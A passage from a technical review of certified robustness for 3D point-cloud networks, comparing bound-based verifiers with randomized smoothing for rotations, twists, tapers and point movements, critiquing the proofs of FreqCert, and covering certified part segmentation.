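Interval-bound training lowers accuracy by about eight percentage points on 64-point clouds. The certified shares are computed only over correctly classified objects, so the benefit is easier to judge over all test objects. About 71% of all test objects are both correctly classified and certified after interval-bound training, compared with about 19% after adversarial training and none after ordinary training.

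A certificate for shifts of 0.01 also covers rotations of up to 0.57° about any axis through the centre, because they move no point of the unit sphere by more than 0.01. Lorenz and colleagues don't report interval-bound training aimed at larger rotations. It would be worth trying, since the bounds for three-axis rotations lose most of their precision inside the network.

### Neighbour graphs and attention

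Lorenz and colleagues certified only versions of PointNet, which dates from 2016, as did Mu and colleagues. Lorenz and colleagues expected future verifiers to handle PointNet's more complex successors. The networks that Li and colleagues discuss in 2026 include PointNet++, which processes local groups of points; DGCNN, which links each point to its neighbours in a graph; and several pretrained transformers, such as Point-BERT, Point-MAE and Uni3D.

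Being limited to PointNet reduces accuracy on clean data only slightly. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, PointNet reached 90.7% on ModelNet40, PointNet++ 93.0% and Uni3D 92.9%. The difference is much larger on damaged clouds, where PointNet's error score was 1.422, compared with 1.072 for PointNet++ and 0.746 for Uni3D. Someone who chooses PointNet to get a deterministic certificate may therefore get a model that is less robust to ordinary sensor damage outside the threat model.

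Neighbour graphs are hard to verify because the list of neighbours can change when points move. For example, if 1,024 points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and each is linked to its 20 nearest neighbours, the 20th neighbour is about 0.28 away and the 21st is only 0.007 further. If each coordinate can shift by 0.01, the distance between two points can change by up to 0.035, so almost every list could change. When one neighbour replaces another, the input to the next layer jumps, and a single linear function can't closely approximate a jump.

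If the layer takes a maximum over the neighbours, a verifier could still find valid bounds by taking the upper bound over every point that might be a neighbour and the lower bound over the points that certainly are. But this makes each maximum larger and less certain, which is what caused the loss of precision in global pooling.

Rotations should be easier, because they leave all distances between points unchanged. PointNet++ groups points by distance, so its groups would stay the same and the verifier could treat them as fixed. DGCNN is harder even for rotations, because after the first layer it determines neighbours by the points' features instead of their positions, and a rotation can change which features are close together.

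Attention in a transformer multiplies features of different points to compute weights, then multiplies those weights by other features. Both steps multiply uncertain quantities, as an alignment network does. Mu and colleagues adapted their product bound from a verifier for transformers, so bounding attention is possible in principle. But the gap in each product grows with the width of both ranges, and a transformer repeats these multiplications in every layer. Point transformers also usually first choose centre points and group the nearest points around them, which reintroduces the problem of changing neighbour lists.

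Some defences add further steps of this kind. Li and colleagues' point selection, for example, ranks points by how many feature maxima each one supplies. Moving the points slightly can change the ranking, so a verifier would have to cover every possible selection.

Methods that only query the network, such as voting and randomized smoothing, avoid all of these obstacles.

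## Certifying transformations by random sampling

Randomized smoothing usually adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate, which gives a poor certificate for rotation. In the 1,024-point cloud used earlier, a turn of 46° has a Euclidean size of about 12.5, far beyond the 1.91 that 100,000 samples can certify at σ = 0.5. Adding the noise to the angle works much better.

### Noise on the angle

For rotation about the vertical (z) axis, the smoothed classifier rotates many copies of the object by random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and takes a vote over the copies. If an attacker has already rotated the object by α, a copy that the classifier rotates by ε has been rotated by α + ε in total, because rotations about the same axis add. The attack therefore only shifts the distribution of angles by α.

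This is Gaussian smoothing applied to one angle instead of 3n coordinates, so the same formula gives the radius, now in degrees. With σ = 20° and pA = 0.99, the radius is 20° × 2.33, or about 46°. The certificate covers every angle from −46° to 46° without splitting the range, and the formula doesn't depend on the number of points.

The number of samples still limits the certified radius. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.001, the radius cannot exceed 2.46σ, so certifying every rotation up to 180° requires a σ of at least 73°. The randomly rotated copies then face in nearly all directions, and the base classifier has to recognise most of them.

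The noise can instead be uniform between −λ and λ. Turning the object by δ replaces a share δ/(2λ) of the angles. In the worst case the winner loses all of that share and the runner-up gains as much, so the label is safe for δ < λ(pA − pB). With λ = 60°, pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05, this gives 54°. For λ = 180° the formula is too cautious. Turning the object doesn't change a uniform distribution over the full circle, so the vote shares are the same for every orientation and any lead is enough to certify the label at every angle.

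### Transformations that do not add up

Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, sort transformations by what happens when the classifier's random transformation follows the attacker's.

They call a transformation additive if the parameters simply add up. Rotation about a fixed axis, shear and twist all have this property when the axis stays the same. (A twist leaves each point's height unchanged, so a second twist adds to the first.) With several parameters, each can have its own noise level σᵢ, and the certificate covers all attacks with

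√(Σ(αᵢ/σᵢ)²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

If σ is 40° for twisting and 10° for rotation, and pA = 0.99, then for a 50° twist combined with a 5° rotation, the left side of the condition is 1.35 and the right side is 2.33, so the certificate covers this combination. The paper also gives a separate condition for twisting combined with rotation, but it contains an extra, undefined factor σ, so the general condition above is safer to use.

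Rotations about arbitrary axes are composable but not additive. Applying two in a row always gives another rotation, but 10° about the x-axis followed by 10° about the y-axis gives a rotation of 14.1° about a new axis. The attack therefore changes the shape of the noise distribution as well as its position. Chu and colleagues found the new distribution too complicated to use directly.

There is a direct certificate for linear transformations, which multiply every point by a matrix I + A, where I is the identity. Applying random noise B after the attack gives I + A + B + BA, so the attack shifts the noise by A and stretches it. To allow for the stretching, the proof lowers the winning class's share to a value p̃. The certified size of A is then s/(1 + s), where s = σΦ⁻¹(p̃). This is always below 1, as it must be, because a matrix A of size 1 can flatten the object completely.

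Tapering isn't even composable. Tapering twice by 0.5 multiplies the object's width by 2.25 at height 1 and by 0.25 at height −1, and no single taper does both. Chu and colleagues call such transformations indirectly composable, because another kind of change, moving each point separately, can turn one tapered copy into another. Those movements do add up, so the certificate can go back to noise on the coordinates:

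1. Choose a grid of tapers across the range.
2. Apply each one to the object and find its certified Euclidean radius by ordinary Gaussian smoothing. With M grid points, allow each an error of α/M, so that the total error stays below α.
3. Calculate the interpolation error, the largest Euclidean distance from any taper in the range to the nearest one on the grid.
4. If all the grid copies get the same label and every radius exceeds the interpolation error, the whole range is certified.

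Changing the taper by t moves a point of the unit sphere by at most t/2. If the range ±R is divided into M equal steps, every taper in it is within R/M of a grid value, so the interpolation error for n points is at most R√n/(2M). For 64 points, R = 0.2 and ten steps, this bound is 0.08. The grid must include both ends of the range, although the printed theorem includes only one of them.

Certifying general rotations requires a grid over the axis and the angle, with about 4πM³ rotations. To cover every rotation up to 10° for a 64-point cloud with certified radii of 0.1, the theorem requires M = 16 in the worst case, or about 51,000 rotations. With the 10,000 noisy copies per grid point that Chu and colleagues use, the certificate takes about 510 million passes through the network.

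Larger clouds also need a finer grid, because the interpolation error is proportional to √n. Going from 64 to 1,024 points takes four times as many steps per parameter. At the same certified radius, this multiplies the computation by four for tapering and by 64 for general rotations. Certificates for additive and linear transformations need no grid, so they avoid this extra computation.

In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) suggest a way to avoid the grid for composable transformations. They bound how fast the winning class's share can fall as the parameters change, then add up these bounds along a path from the unaltered input to the attacked one. They certified 49% of ImageNet photographs against shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, compared with 28% for TSS, the image method whose theorems Chu and colleagues build on. They tested only images, but the definition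 of composable also fits general 3D rotations. They estimate the bounds numerically from samples, so a rigorous certificate would also have to account for the estimation error.

### 3DeformRS

*3DeformRS* describes every transformation by the displacement it gives each point. If ν(φ) is the set of displacements for parameters φ, the smoothed classifier takes a vote over clouds p + ν(φ + ε) with random ε. For uniform noise, the theorem guarantees the same winner at φ + δ if the absolute values of δ's entries sum to at most λ(pA − pB). For Gaussian noise, the Euclidean length of δ must stay within the usual radius. The experiments use uniform noise for rotations and Gaussian noise for all other transformations.

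The paper applies this to ten cases: rotation about one, two or three axes, shear, twist, taper, translation, affine transformations with and without translation, and separate noise on every coordinate. (An affine transformation is a linear one plus a shift.)

For half of these transformations, the theorem does not give a certificate against an attacker. It adds δ to the noise and transforms the original object once, whereas a real classifier receives an object that the attacker has already transformed and transforms it again. The two procedures are equivalent only if the transformation is additive. They differ for tapering, rotation about two or three axes and both affine cases, although the paper treats them as equivalent. The results for these cases can still indicate how sensitive a network is to the transformation parameters.

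The table gives average certified radii for three of the additive cases, with angles converted to degrees. All clouds have 1,024 points, and each certificate uses 1,000 samples with an error probability of 0.001. CurveNet is a network that collects features along sequences of neighbouring points.

| Network | z-rotation, ModelNet40 | z-rotation, ScanObjectNN | Twist, ModelNet40 | Twist, ScanObjectNN | Shear, ModelNet40 | Shear, ScanObjectNN |
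|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 151° | 17° | 142° | 52° | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| PointNet++ | 83° | 22° | 95° | 51° | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| DGCNN | 74° | 18° | 102° | 53° | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| CurveNet | 44° | 29° | 87° | 71° | 0.56 | 0.51 |

PointNet ranks first in robustness to rotation on ModelNet40 but last on ScanObjectNN, probably because only its ModelNet40 version was trained on randomly rotated objects. In a separate experiment, training PointNet++ and DGCNN on transformed objects raised certified accuracy in most cases and changed ordinary accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. Training on twisted objects also improved robustness to rotation.

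These radii are somewhat optimistic, because the paper tries several noise levels and keeps the largest radius for each object. Each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier, and a deployed system has to fix the level in advance, because an attacker could influence a choice based on the input. The comparison with 3DCertify tries up to 18 levels, which also raises the chance of a wrong certificate from 0.1% to as much as 1.8% per object.

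That comparison uses the networks that Lorenz and colleagues trained. For z-rotations of up to 3°, sampling certified 97.8% of correctly classified objects at 64 points and 100% at 1,024, while 3DCertify certified 93.5% and 37.1%. But 3DCertify covered the whole range in one run. When the range was split into 2° pieces, 3DCertify certified 99% at 64 points, so the methods are about equal for small clouds. Splitting might also narrow the gap at 1,024 points.

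The same experiments help show whether 3DCertify certifies so few three-axis rotations because of the number of parameters or because its network had trained only on z-rotations. *3DeformRS* reports 3DCertify results for tilts about the x-axis alone:

| Range about the x-axis | ±1° | ±5° | ±10° | ±15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by 3DCertify | 98% | 93% | 79% | 54% |

At ±1°, which takes a single run, the tilt is as easy to certify as a z-rotation, but rotations about all three axes together gave only 73.9%. The number of rotation parameters therefore explains the loss for small ranges. Training matters more for large ranges, since the same network reached 97% for z-rotations of ±20°.

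The abstract of *3DeformRS* claims a certificate three times larger and 20 times faster for 1,024-point clouds. The claim of a larger certificate rests on the comparison of 100% with 37.1%, but speed was measured on 64-point clouds. For rotation about one axis on a CPU, 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds for ±1° and 89,000 for ±10°, apparently for all 100 objects. Sampling took about 40 seconds per noise level, whatever the range. The factor of 20 assumes 100 noise levels, which the paper calls unnecessary. With 18 levels, sampling would be about 18 times faster than 3DCertify at ±1° and 120 times faster at ±10°. A graphics processor makes sampling another five times faster.

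### Results of TPC

Chu and colleagues tested PointNets on 64-point clouds from ModelNet40. They report certified accuracy over all test objects, with an error probability of 0.001:

| Transformation | Range | Chu and colleagues | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-rotation | ±60° | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| | ±180° | 81.3% | not reported |
| Rotation, three axes | ±5° each | 69.2% | 49.6% |
| Rotation about any axis | up to 15° | 55.5% | not reported |
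| Shear | 0.03 | 83.4% | 59.8% |
| Twist | ±20° | 83.8% | 20.3% |
| | ±180° | 64.3% | not reported |
| Taper | ±0.2 | 76.5% | 23.9% |
| Twist, taper and z-rotation | ±20°, ±0.2, ±1° | 63.1% | 4.6% |

The 20.3% for twisting is the same result as the 23.9% reported by Lorenz and colleagues, who divided by the number of correctly classified objects. Chu and colleagues converted those figures to shares of all objects, apparently by multiplying by an accuracy of about 85%. Lorenz and colleagues tested 100 objects and certified 22 against the twist and 88 against z-rotations of ±60°. With so few objects, the difference for z-rotation is too small to favour either method, but the gap for twisting is still very large.

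The shear ranges also differ slightly, because 3DCertify applies the limit of 0.03 to each of two parameters, while the sampling method applies it to their combined Euclidean length. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because sampling still certified 82.2% at a limit of 0.1, which includes every shear in 3DCertify's range.

The models were also trained differently. Chu and colleagues trained a base classifier for each transformation on transformed copies, with an extra term that rewards consistent answers, while 3DCertify's network was never trained on twisted objects. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because the PointNet in *3DeformRS* had no twist training either, and smoothing still certified an average twist of 142° on ModelNet40. A more important difference is that 3DCertify appears not to have split the range for twisting.

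The sampling method's certified accuracy for z-rotations of ±3° rose from 87.4% with 128 points per cloud to 90.5% with 1,024, whereas 3DCertify's falls as clouds grow. Replacing PointNet with CurveNet, a better base classifier, raised the sampling method's certified accuracy from 64.3% to 86.2% for twists of ±180° and from 76.5% to 88.6% for tapers of ±0.2.

### Choosing between sampling and bounding

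Sampling is the only practical choice for networks such as DGCNN and CurveNet, which the existing verifiers for transformations can't handle. It is also better for large clouds and for additive transformations with several parameters, because extra parameters don't increase the number of samples. For general rotations and for combinations that include tapering, both sampling and verification need a grid that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

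But a sampling certificate applies only to the vote, so it gives someone assessing a network already in use no guarantee about that network unless the operator agrees to replace its single answer with a vote. 3DCertify proves its result for the network itself and adds no computation when the network is in use.

The vote multiplies the computation needed for every prediction, typically by 1,000 or more. This is practical with a small PointNet, for which Chu and colleagues report 3.1 milliseconds per cloud for z-rotation and 10.6 for tapering. These are presumably prediction times, since certifying a taper takes 10,000 samples at every grid point. The extra passes would be harder to accommodate with a large network, or in a vehicle that has to classify many objects many times a second.

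The small probability of error is less of a problem, because reducing it weakens the guarantee only slightly, as with PointGuard. In *3DeformRS*, the average radius for three-axis rotation stayed at about 0.22 radians as the allowed probability of error fell from 1% to 0.001%.

For a PointNet on about 64 points and rotation about one axis, bounding certifies about as many objects as sampling. Its proofs are deterministic, and it adds no computation to each prediction, so it is the better choice in this setting if the user can wait for the verifier to run.

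Both methods assume that the attacker transforms a fixed set of points. If someone turns a real object in front of a scanner, the scanner also records different parts of its surface, and neither certificate covers that change.

If rotation is the only concern, a network that uses only quantities unchanged by rotation, such as distances between points, needs neither method. It gives every rotated copy the same label, apart from rounding errors. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* compares such networks, on ten ModelNet40 classes, with standard ones that learn invariance from rotated training data. On rotated objects, the rotation-invariant RIConv++ reached 90.0% accuracy and the best standard network 88.5%. Averaged over many kinds of damage to the clouds, RIConv++ tied with the standard network PointMLP at 82.3%. Networks with built-in rotation invariance therefore seem to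 lose little accuracy, but they have no guarantee against shear, taper or twist.

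## Certifying small movements of every point

Most of the certificates so far don't cover an attacker who moves each point slightly and separately. The voting methods cover only a limited number of edited points, and the certificates for rotation or twisting cover only movements that follow a formula. Gaussian smoothing covers this attacker as long as the Euclidean size of the whole movement stays within a limit. The paper on FreqCert, the later voting method mentioned above, claims much better results, but its proof is invalid.

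### Gaussian noise on every coordinate

A cloud of n points is a list of 3n coordinates, and the smoothed classifier adds noise to each of them. The radius formula of Cohen and colleagues applies unchanged and bounds the Euclidean length of the perturbation over all 3n coordinates.

With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 samples, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 0.80. This is enough to cover 1,024 points that each move by 0.025, because 0.025 × √1,024 = 0.80. It is not enough to cover a single point that moves across the unit sphere, a distance of 2, which is why smoothing scored 0% against 50 perturbed points in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

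The table shows how the noise affects a cloud of 1,024 points and the most that a certificate could cover with 10,000 samples and α = 0.001.

| σ | Average distance the noise moves a point | Euclidean size of the noise | Largest certifiable radius | Movement per point if all move equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 2.8 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 5.5 | 0.32 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 13.9 | 0.80 | 0.025 |
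| 0.50 | 0.80 | 27.7 | 1.60 | 0.050 |

In every row, the noise moves a point 16 times as far as an attacker can move it under the certificate. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of points.

*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) reports that the average ModelNet40 cloud has a Euclidean norm of 19.17. With 1,024 points, that puts a typical point about 0.6 from the centre. Noise of σ = 0.25 typically moves a point by nearly three quarters of that distance, and noise of σ = 0.5 moves it by more than the full distance. At σ = 0.5, the legs of a chair disappear into a fuzzy ball. The ball still has roughly the chair's proportions, and a network can estimate them by averaging over a thousand points, but it has to learn to do so.

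The measured results vary widely, probably because of differences in training. *3DeformRS* applied Gaussian smoothing to four networks that had not been trained on noisy clouds. Their average certified radii on ModelNet40 ranged from 0.07 for PointNet++ to 0.10 for DGCNN, even though the experiment kept the best of several noise levels for each object. A radius of 0.10 lets all 1,024 points move by only 0.003 each. *3DeformRS* acknowledges that the high number of dimensions limits this certificate to imperceptible changes.

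Liu and colleagues had more success with large noise. They chose σ = 0.5 for their smoothing baseline because this made its accuracy without an attack similar to PointGuard's. That accuracy must have been at least 73%, since PointGuard certified 73.4% of the objects against 50 deletions. Their clouds had 2,048 points, which makes averaging easier. They don't describe how they trained the baseline, but an untrained network would be unlikely to do so well.

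For the networks that bound propagation can handle, the verifiers described earlier offer deterministic certificates against small movements. Smoothing works with any network.

### Using what the classifier ignores

Gaussian smoothing is especially weak against movements that should not matter. If every point moves by 0.1 in the same direction, the combined movement has a Euclidean size of 3.2, twice the largest radius in the table, even though a classifier that centres each cloud would give the same output.

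Schuchardt and Günnemann showed that if the base classifier gives the same label to every shifted, rotated or reordered copy of a cloud, the smoothed classifier does too, because Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction and for every point. An attacker's cloud therefore keeps the original's label if it can be shifted or rotated back to within the certified radius of the original.

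In practice, only the way of measuring the attack changes:

- If the base classifier ignores shifts, subtract the average movement from every point's movement before computing the Euclidean size.
- If it ignores rotations, first rotate the attacked cloud to fit the original as closely as possible. A singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, gives the best rotation.
- If it ignores the order of the points, as PointNet does, use the pairing of points that gives the smallest size.

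The shift correction adds almost no computation, since the base classifier only has to centre each noisy copy. Correcting for rotation takes more computation. Schuchardt and Günnemann aligned each cloud with its principal axes, ran the network on every possible pose and averaged the scores.

They tested the method with σ = 0.1 on random movements of size 0.1, followed by a rotation of up to 10°. Ordinary smoothing certified almost nothing at 2°, mostly because the sampling ceiling limited the radius to 0.32, and a 2° turn of an average ModelNet40 cloud has a size of about 0.55. With the rotation correction, the certified share stayed almost constant up to 10°.

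They also derived the best possible certificate for a classifier that ignores rotations. It is strictly stronger in theory than the simple correction, but it guaranteed no additional samples in the rotation experiments, so the simple correction is enough.

### How FreqCert works

FreqCert replaces noise with a vote over parts of the cloud, like PointCert, but it tries to choose the parts so that small movements don't change them. Zhou and colleagues describe these steps:

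1. Link each point to its nearest neighbours. Give each link the weight exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the two points.
2. Form the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each point's total link weight on the diagonal and the negative link weights elsewhere. Compute its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every point.
3. Keep the K = 128 eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues. The first of these vary slowly across the object, and later ones vary more quickly, so they play the role of low and high frequencies. Expressing the coordinates in terms of them is called a graph Fourier transform.
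4. For each point, find the eigenvector with the largest squared entry at that point. Its index, from 0 to 127, is the point's dominant frequency.
5. Divide the indices into m = 32 bands. For each band, draw 128 points at random, favouring those whose dominant frequency is near the band's centre. The resulting slices overlap.
6. Classify every slice and take the majority label.

The base classifier also trains on slices. Zhou and colleagues report nonzero certified accuracy on ModelNet40 up to a total movement of 0.12, using DGCNN as the base classifier. Their smoothing baseline at σ = 0.5 certified nothing beyond 0.02.

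Zhou and colleagues call FreqCert the first certification framework for small movements of every point, to the best of their knowledge. But Schuchardt and Günnemann pointed out in 2022 that earlier work had already used Gaussian smoothing on point clouds. It was a baseline in PointGuard and a special case in the method of Chu and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues object that smoothing needs an input of fixed size and that small movements can change neighbour lists or preprocessing. However, their threat model keeps the number of points fixed, and the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that recomputes its neighbour lists for every noisy copy.

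### An implausibly weak baseline

By the radius formula, certifying a radius of 0.02 at σ = 0.5 requires a provable vote share of Φ(0.02/0.5), or 51.6%. A smoothing baseline that certifies nothing beyond 0.02 therefore never had a provable share above 51.6% for the correct label on any test object. A share of 60% would have matched FreqCert's radius of 0.12.

The baseline's certified accuracy is close to zero at every radius, which suggests that its network cannot classify noisy clouds. Zhou and colleagues say that they trained FreqCert's classifier on slices, but they don't mention training the baseline on noise, and they report only one noise level. They describe σ = 0.5 as a reasonable trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, which is hard to reconcile with the baseline's near-zero certified accuracy.

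The average radius of 0.10 for DGCNN in *3DeformRS* also shows that smoothing can work beyond 0.02, because some objects must have a radius at least as large as the average. A fair comparison would train the base classifier separately for several noise levels, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, and plot one curve for each.

### Do unchanged slices give unchanged votes?

FreqCert's first theorem states that if the total movement is small enough, every point stays in its slice, and therefore the prediction for each slice stays the same. This inference is wrong, because points may still move within a slice, which could change the prediction for that slice.

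One counterexample is a base classifier that labels a slice "chair" if every point in it belongs to the original cloud, and "table" otherwise. It labels all 32 slices of the original cloud "chair". Shifting the whole cloud by a millionth of its radius preserves all the distances between points, so the graph, the eigenvectors and the dominant frequencies stay the same. Each slice therefore contains the same points at shifted positions, and all 32 votes change to "table".

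The theorems place no condition on the base classifier, so this refutes them for every positive radius. No real network behaves like that, but to cover real networks the proof would need some limit on how much their output can change, and it has none.

### Do the slices stay unchanged?

The rest of the proof tries to show that a point keeps its dominant frequency if it moves by less than a threshold

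T = gΔλ/(4√K).

Here g is the point's "spectral margin", based on the distance from its dominant frequency to the band centres, and Δλ is the gap between two neighbouring eigenvalues at index K. Several steps fail, and a reader can check each by hand.

The algorithm compares the eigenvectors' entries at a point, but the proof compares the squares of uᵀp, where u is an eigenvector and p is the point. This product is undefined because u has one entry for each of the cloud's 1,024 points, while p has three coordinates.

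**The eigenvectors move too.** The proof changes p but keeps u fixed, even though u comes from a graph built on the points that moved. That graph can change abruptly. In the earlier example of 1,024 points spread evenly over a sphere, the 20th neighbour was about 0.28 away, so its link has a weight of exp(−0.28²), or about 0.92. If another point moves slightly closer and takes its place, the link can vanish at once. Losing one link of this weight changes the Laplacian by up to 1.85 in matrix norm, while neighbouring eigenvalues of such a graph are typically only a few hundredths apart, so the eigenvectors can change substantially.

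A point's dominant frequency changes when another eigenvector's squared entry at that point overtakes the largest one, so the relevant margin is the gap between the two largest values. Zhou and colleagues cite an approximation to claim that this gap is at least T, but T depends on where the dominant index lies within the bands, which is unrelated to the second-largest value. In a graph of two linked points, for example, both eigenvectors have entries of size 0.71 at each point, so the gap is zero even though the eigenvalues differ. When the two largest values are nearly tied, a tiny movement can change the dominant frequency from 5 to 90.

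**The printed margin is zero for many points.** With K = 128 and 32 bands, the band centres are 2, 6, 10, ..., 126. The printed formula defines g as the distance to the nearest centre, which is zero for a quarter of all indices. Both theorems then give a radius of zero for almost any real cloud, so this formula cannot have produced the reported results. The surrounding text refers to the centre of any *other* band, which would give a positive margin, and the experiments presumably used that definition.

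The proof uses a false inequality. It bounds the change in each squared value by 2x + x², where x is the distance the point moves. The next step requires 2x + x² to be less than x/2 when x is below 1/4. This is false for every positive x, because 2x alone is four times x/2. If T = 0.01, for example, the threshold allows the point to move by 0.009. The squared values can then change by about 0.018, more than the gap of 0.01 that the proof relies on.

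Without the other errors, the last one would be easy to fix. The largest value can fall by 2x + x² while the runner-up rises by the same amount, so x would have to stay below roughly T/4, about a quarter of the printed threshold.

### A radius 64 times too large

The second theorem lets some points change their slices, provided that the majority survives. It should follow from adding up the squared thresholds of the points that the attacker has to push over. If p points may change, the attacker needs to push p + 1, which takes a total movement of at least

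(Δλ/(4√K)) × √(g₁² + … + gₚ₊₁²),

where the g's are the smallest margins in the cloud. The paper prints (Δλ√K/8) in place of the first factor. The square root of K has moved from the denominator to the numerator. Dividing one factor by the other gives K/2, so at K = 128 the printed radius is 64 times what the thresholds support. The two agree only for K = 2.

Something must be wrong, because the two theorems disagree when p = 0. In that case, no point may change its slice, so both theorems guarantee the same thing and should give the same radius. The paper calls the first theorem's radius tight, but the second theorem's is 64 times as large.

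Dividing the main experiment's 0.12 by 64 gives 0.0019, and the repaired inequality would reduce it to about 0.0005. At either value, the claimed advantage over smoothing would disappear even if everything else were right. Neither value is a corrected certificate, because the other errors remain.

The way the second theorem counts votes is also wrong:

- It allows up to 15 of the 32 slices to change, whatever the vote was. That is safe only if the vote was close to unanimous. If "chair" leads "table" by 20 votes to 12, five switched votes are enough to reverse the result. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues for PointCert uses the actual lead.
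- It assumes that a point can affect only the few slices in which it may appear. But the sampling weights never reach exactly zero, so any point could appear in any slice. One changed weight also alters the probabilities for all the other points in that band.

The definition of certified robustness limits how far each point may move, while the theorems and experiments limit the total movement. The radius of 0.12 is a total, so if 1,024 points share it equally, each can move by only about 0.004.

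### What remains of FreqCert

Without a valid proof, FreqCert is best regarded as an uncertified defence, but it may still be robust, and some of its test results are promising. Zhou and colleagues report that it kept more than 70% accuracy under a gradient-based attack with a total movement of 1.0. At 1.25, its accuracy with a PointNet base classifier was 78.9%, compared with 74.8% for the uncertified defence DUP-Net. However, they don't describe adapting the attack to FreqCert's slicing and voting, and an attack that did so might reduce accuracy further.

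A repair would need a certificate against movement for the base classifier's prediction on each slice, for example from Gaussian smoothing or a deterministic verifier. If the slices don't overlap and their membership is fixed, an attacker flipping several slices must move the points in each one by at least its certified radius, and the squares of these movements add up. With 32 unanimous slices, each certified to 0.1, forcing a tie takes 16 flips and a total movement of at least √16 × 0.1 = 0.4. Overlapping slices would weaken this bound, because one movement could affect several of them.

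Keeping the membership fixed is the harder part. It would require link weights that fade smoothly to zero instead of a list of nearest neighbours, a bound on how far the eigenvectors can turn, and a margin based on the actual gap between the two largest entries. Standard results on eigenvectors, such as the Davis–Kahan theorem, require well-separated eigenvalues, which symmetric objects often lack. For example, a perfectly round bottle has pairs of equal eigenvalues, and the choice of eigenvectors for each pair is arbitrary.

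No correction has appeared. The version that Zhou and colleagues published at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026 has the same radius formula and refers to the earlier preprint for the proofs. The paper's page on the conference website lists neither code nor an erratum. Without the code, readers cannot tell which definition of the margin produced the published curves.

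## Certifying segmentation and object detection

The certificates so far cover a single output, the label of a whole object. A segmentation network instead labels every point, for example as the seat or the leg of a chair. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Segmentation and detection models produce many outputs, so a certificate must specify which ones have to stay the same. For segmentation, requiring every point to keep its label is usually too strict, because labels change easily on the border between two parts. Researchers therefore report the share of points that provably keep their labels.

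### Part segmentation with linear bounds

Lorenz and colleagues applied 3DCertify, their verifier based on linear bounds, to ShapeNet-Part, a dataset of 3D models with a part label for every point. They trained a segmentation version of PointNet on clouds of 64 points and split the rotations about the vertical axis into 5° pieces. The table shows the share of correctly labelled points that they certified.

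| Bounds | Certified at ±5° | Certified at ±10° |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 44.1% | 32.2% |
| Refined intervals | 50.5% | 46.5% |
| DeepG | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| Taylor | 96.5% | 95.6% |

At ±10°, this leaves about three uncertified points in a cloud of 64. With 1,024 points, they still certified 95.5% of them at ±5°. For whole-object labels, the certified share had fallen from 93.5% to 37.1% when the cloud grew from 64 to 1,024 points, with pieces of similar width. The difference is likely because a segmentation PointNet combines the pooled features with each point's own features, which never pass through the pooling layer.

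These proofs are deterministic, so at every angle in the range, all the certified points keep their labels. A method based on random sampling has to allow for errors across thousands of points.

### Thousands of votes at once

In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) add Gaussian noise to all the coordinates, segment many noisy copies of the cloud and hold a separate vote for each point. Each copy provides a label for every point, so voting on more points doesn't in itself require more copies.

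Fischer and colleagues choose a threshold τ, such as 0.75, and abstain on any point whose most common label appears in a fraction τ or less of the noisy copies. All the other points get the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). Abstaining prevents a few unstable points from weakening the certificate for the rest. If the method treated the whole labelling as one answer, and each of 2,048 points independently kept its label in 99.9% of the copies, all the labels would be unchanged in only about 13% of the copies. If it certified each point separately and reported the smallest radius, a single border point could reduce that radius to zero.

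The number of tests is also a problem. With an error probability of 0.001 per point, a cloud of 2,048 points could have two wrong certificates on average. The procedure, called SegCertify, keeps the probability of even one error in the cloud below α:

1. Segment a small batch of noisy copies (100 for point clouds) and note the leading label of each point.
2. Segment n fresh copies and count the votes for that label.
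3. For each point, compute a p-value, the probability of at least this many votes if the label's true share were only τ.
4. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on. At the first failure, abstain on that point and all those after it.

Step 4 is the Holm correction. The simpler Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with α/N. With α = 0.03 and p-values of 0.005, 0.012 and 0.02, Bonferroni accepts only the first, because its limit is 0.01. Holm accepts all three, because its limits are 0.01, 0.015 and 0.03.

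Large thresholds require many samples. A point's p-value is τⁿ even when all n copies agree, and at least one point's p-value must fall below α/N. For 2,048 points and α = 0.001, this takes 284 copies at τ = 0.95 and about 1,450 at τ = 0.99.

The paper's theorem is slightly too strong. It states that the model with the threshold gives the same output for every movement within the radius, but the proof shows only that the winning label keeps more than half of the votes, which may be too few to avoid abstention. At τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, for example, a total movement of 0.008 could make the model abstain on a point whose label had 76% of the votes, although the certified radius is 0.17. An attacker within the radius can't give a certified point a different label, but may be able to make the model abstain on it. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*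 (2024) repeats the stronger statement.

### Results for point clouds

Fischer and colleagues tested PointNet++ on 100 ShapeNet clouds of 2,048 points, scaled to the unit sphere. Some of their networks also receive the surface normal at each point, which is the direction the surface faces. Each network in the table was trained with the noise level used for certification. "Correct" means the share of all points that the method both labels correctly and certifies.

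| σ | τ | Radius | Correct, positions only | Abstained | Correct, with normals | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 62% | 32% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 41% | 56% | 62% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 20% | 78% | 39% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 47% | 44% | 67% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 30% | 67% | 53% | 41% |
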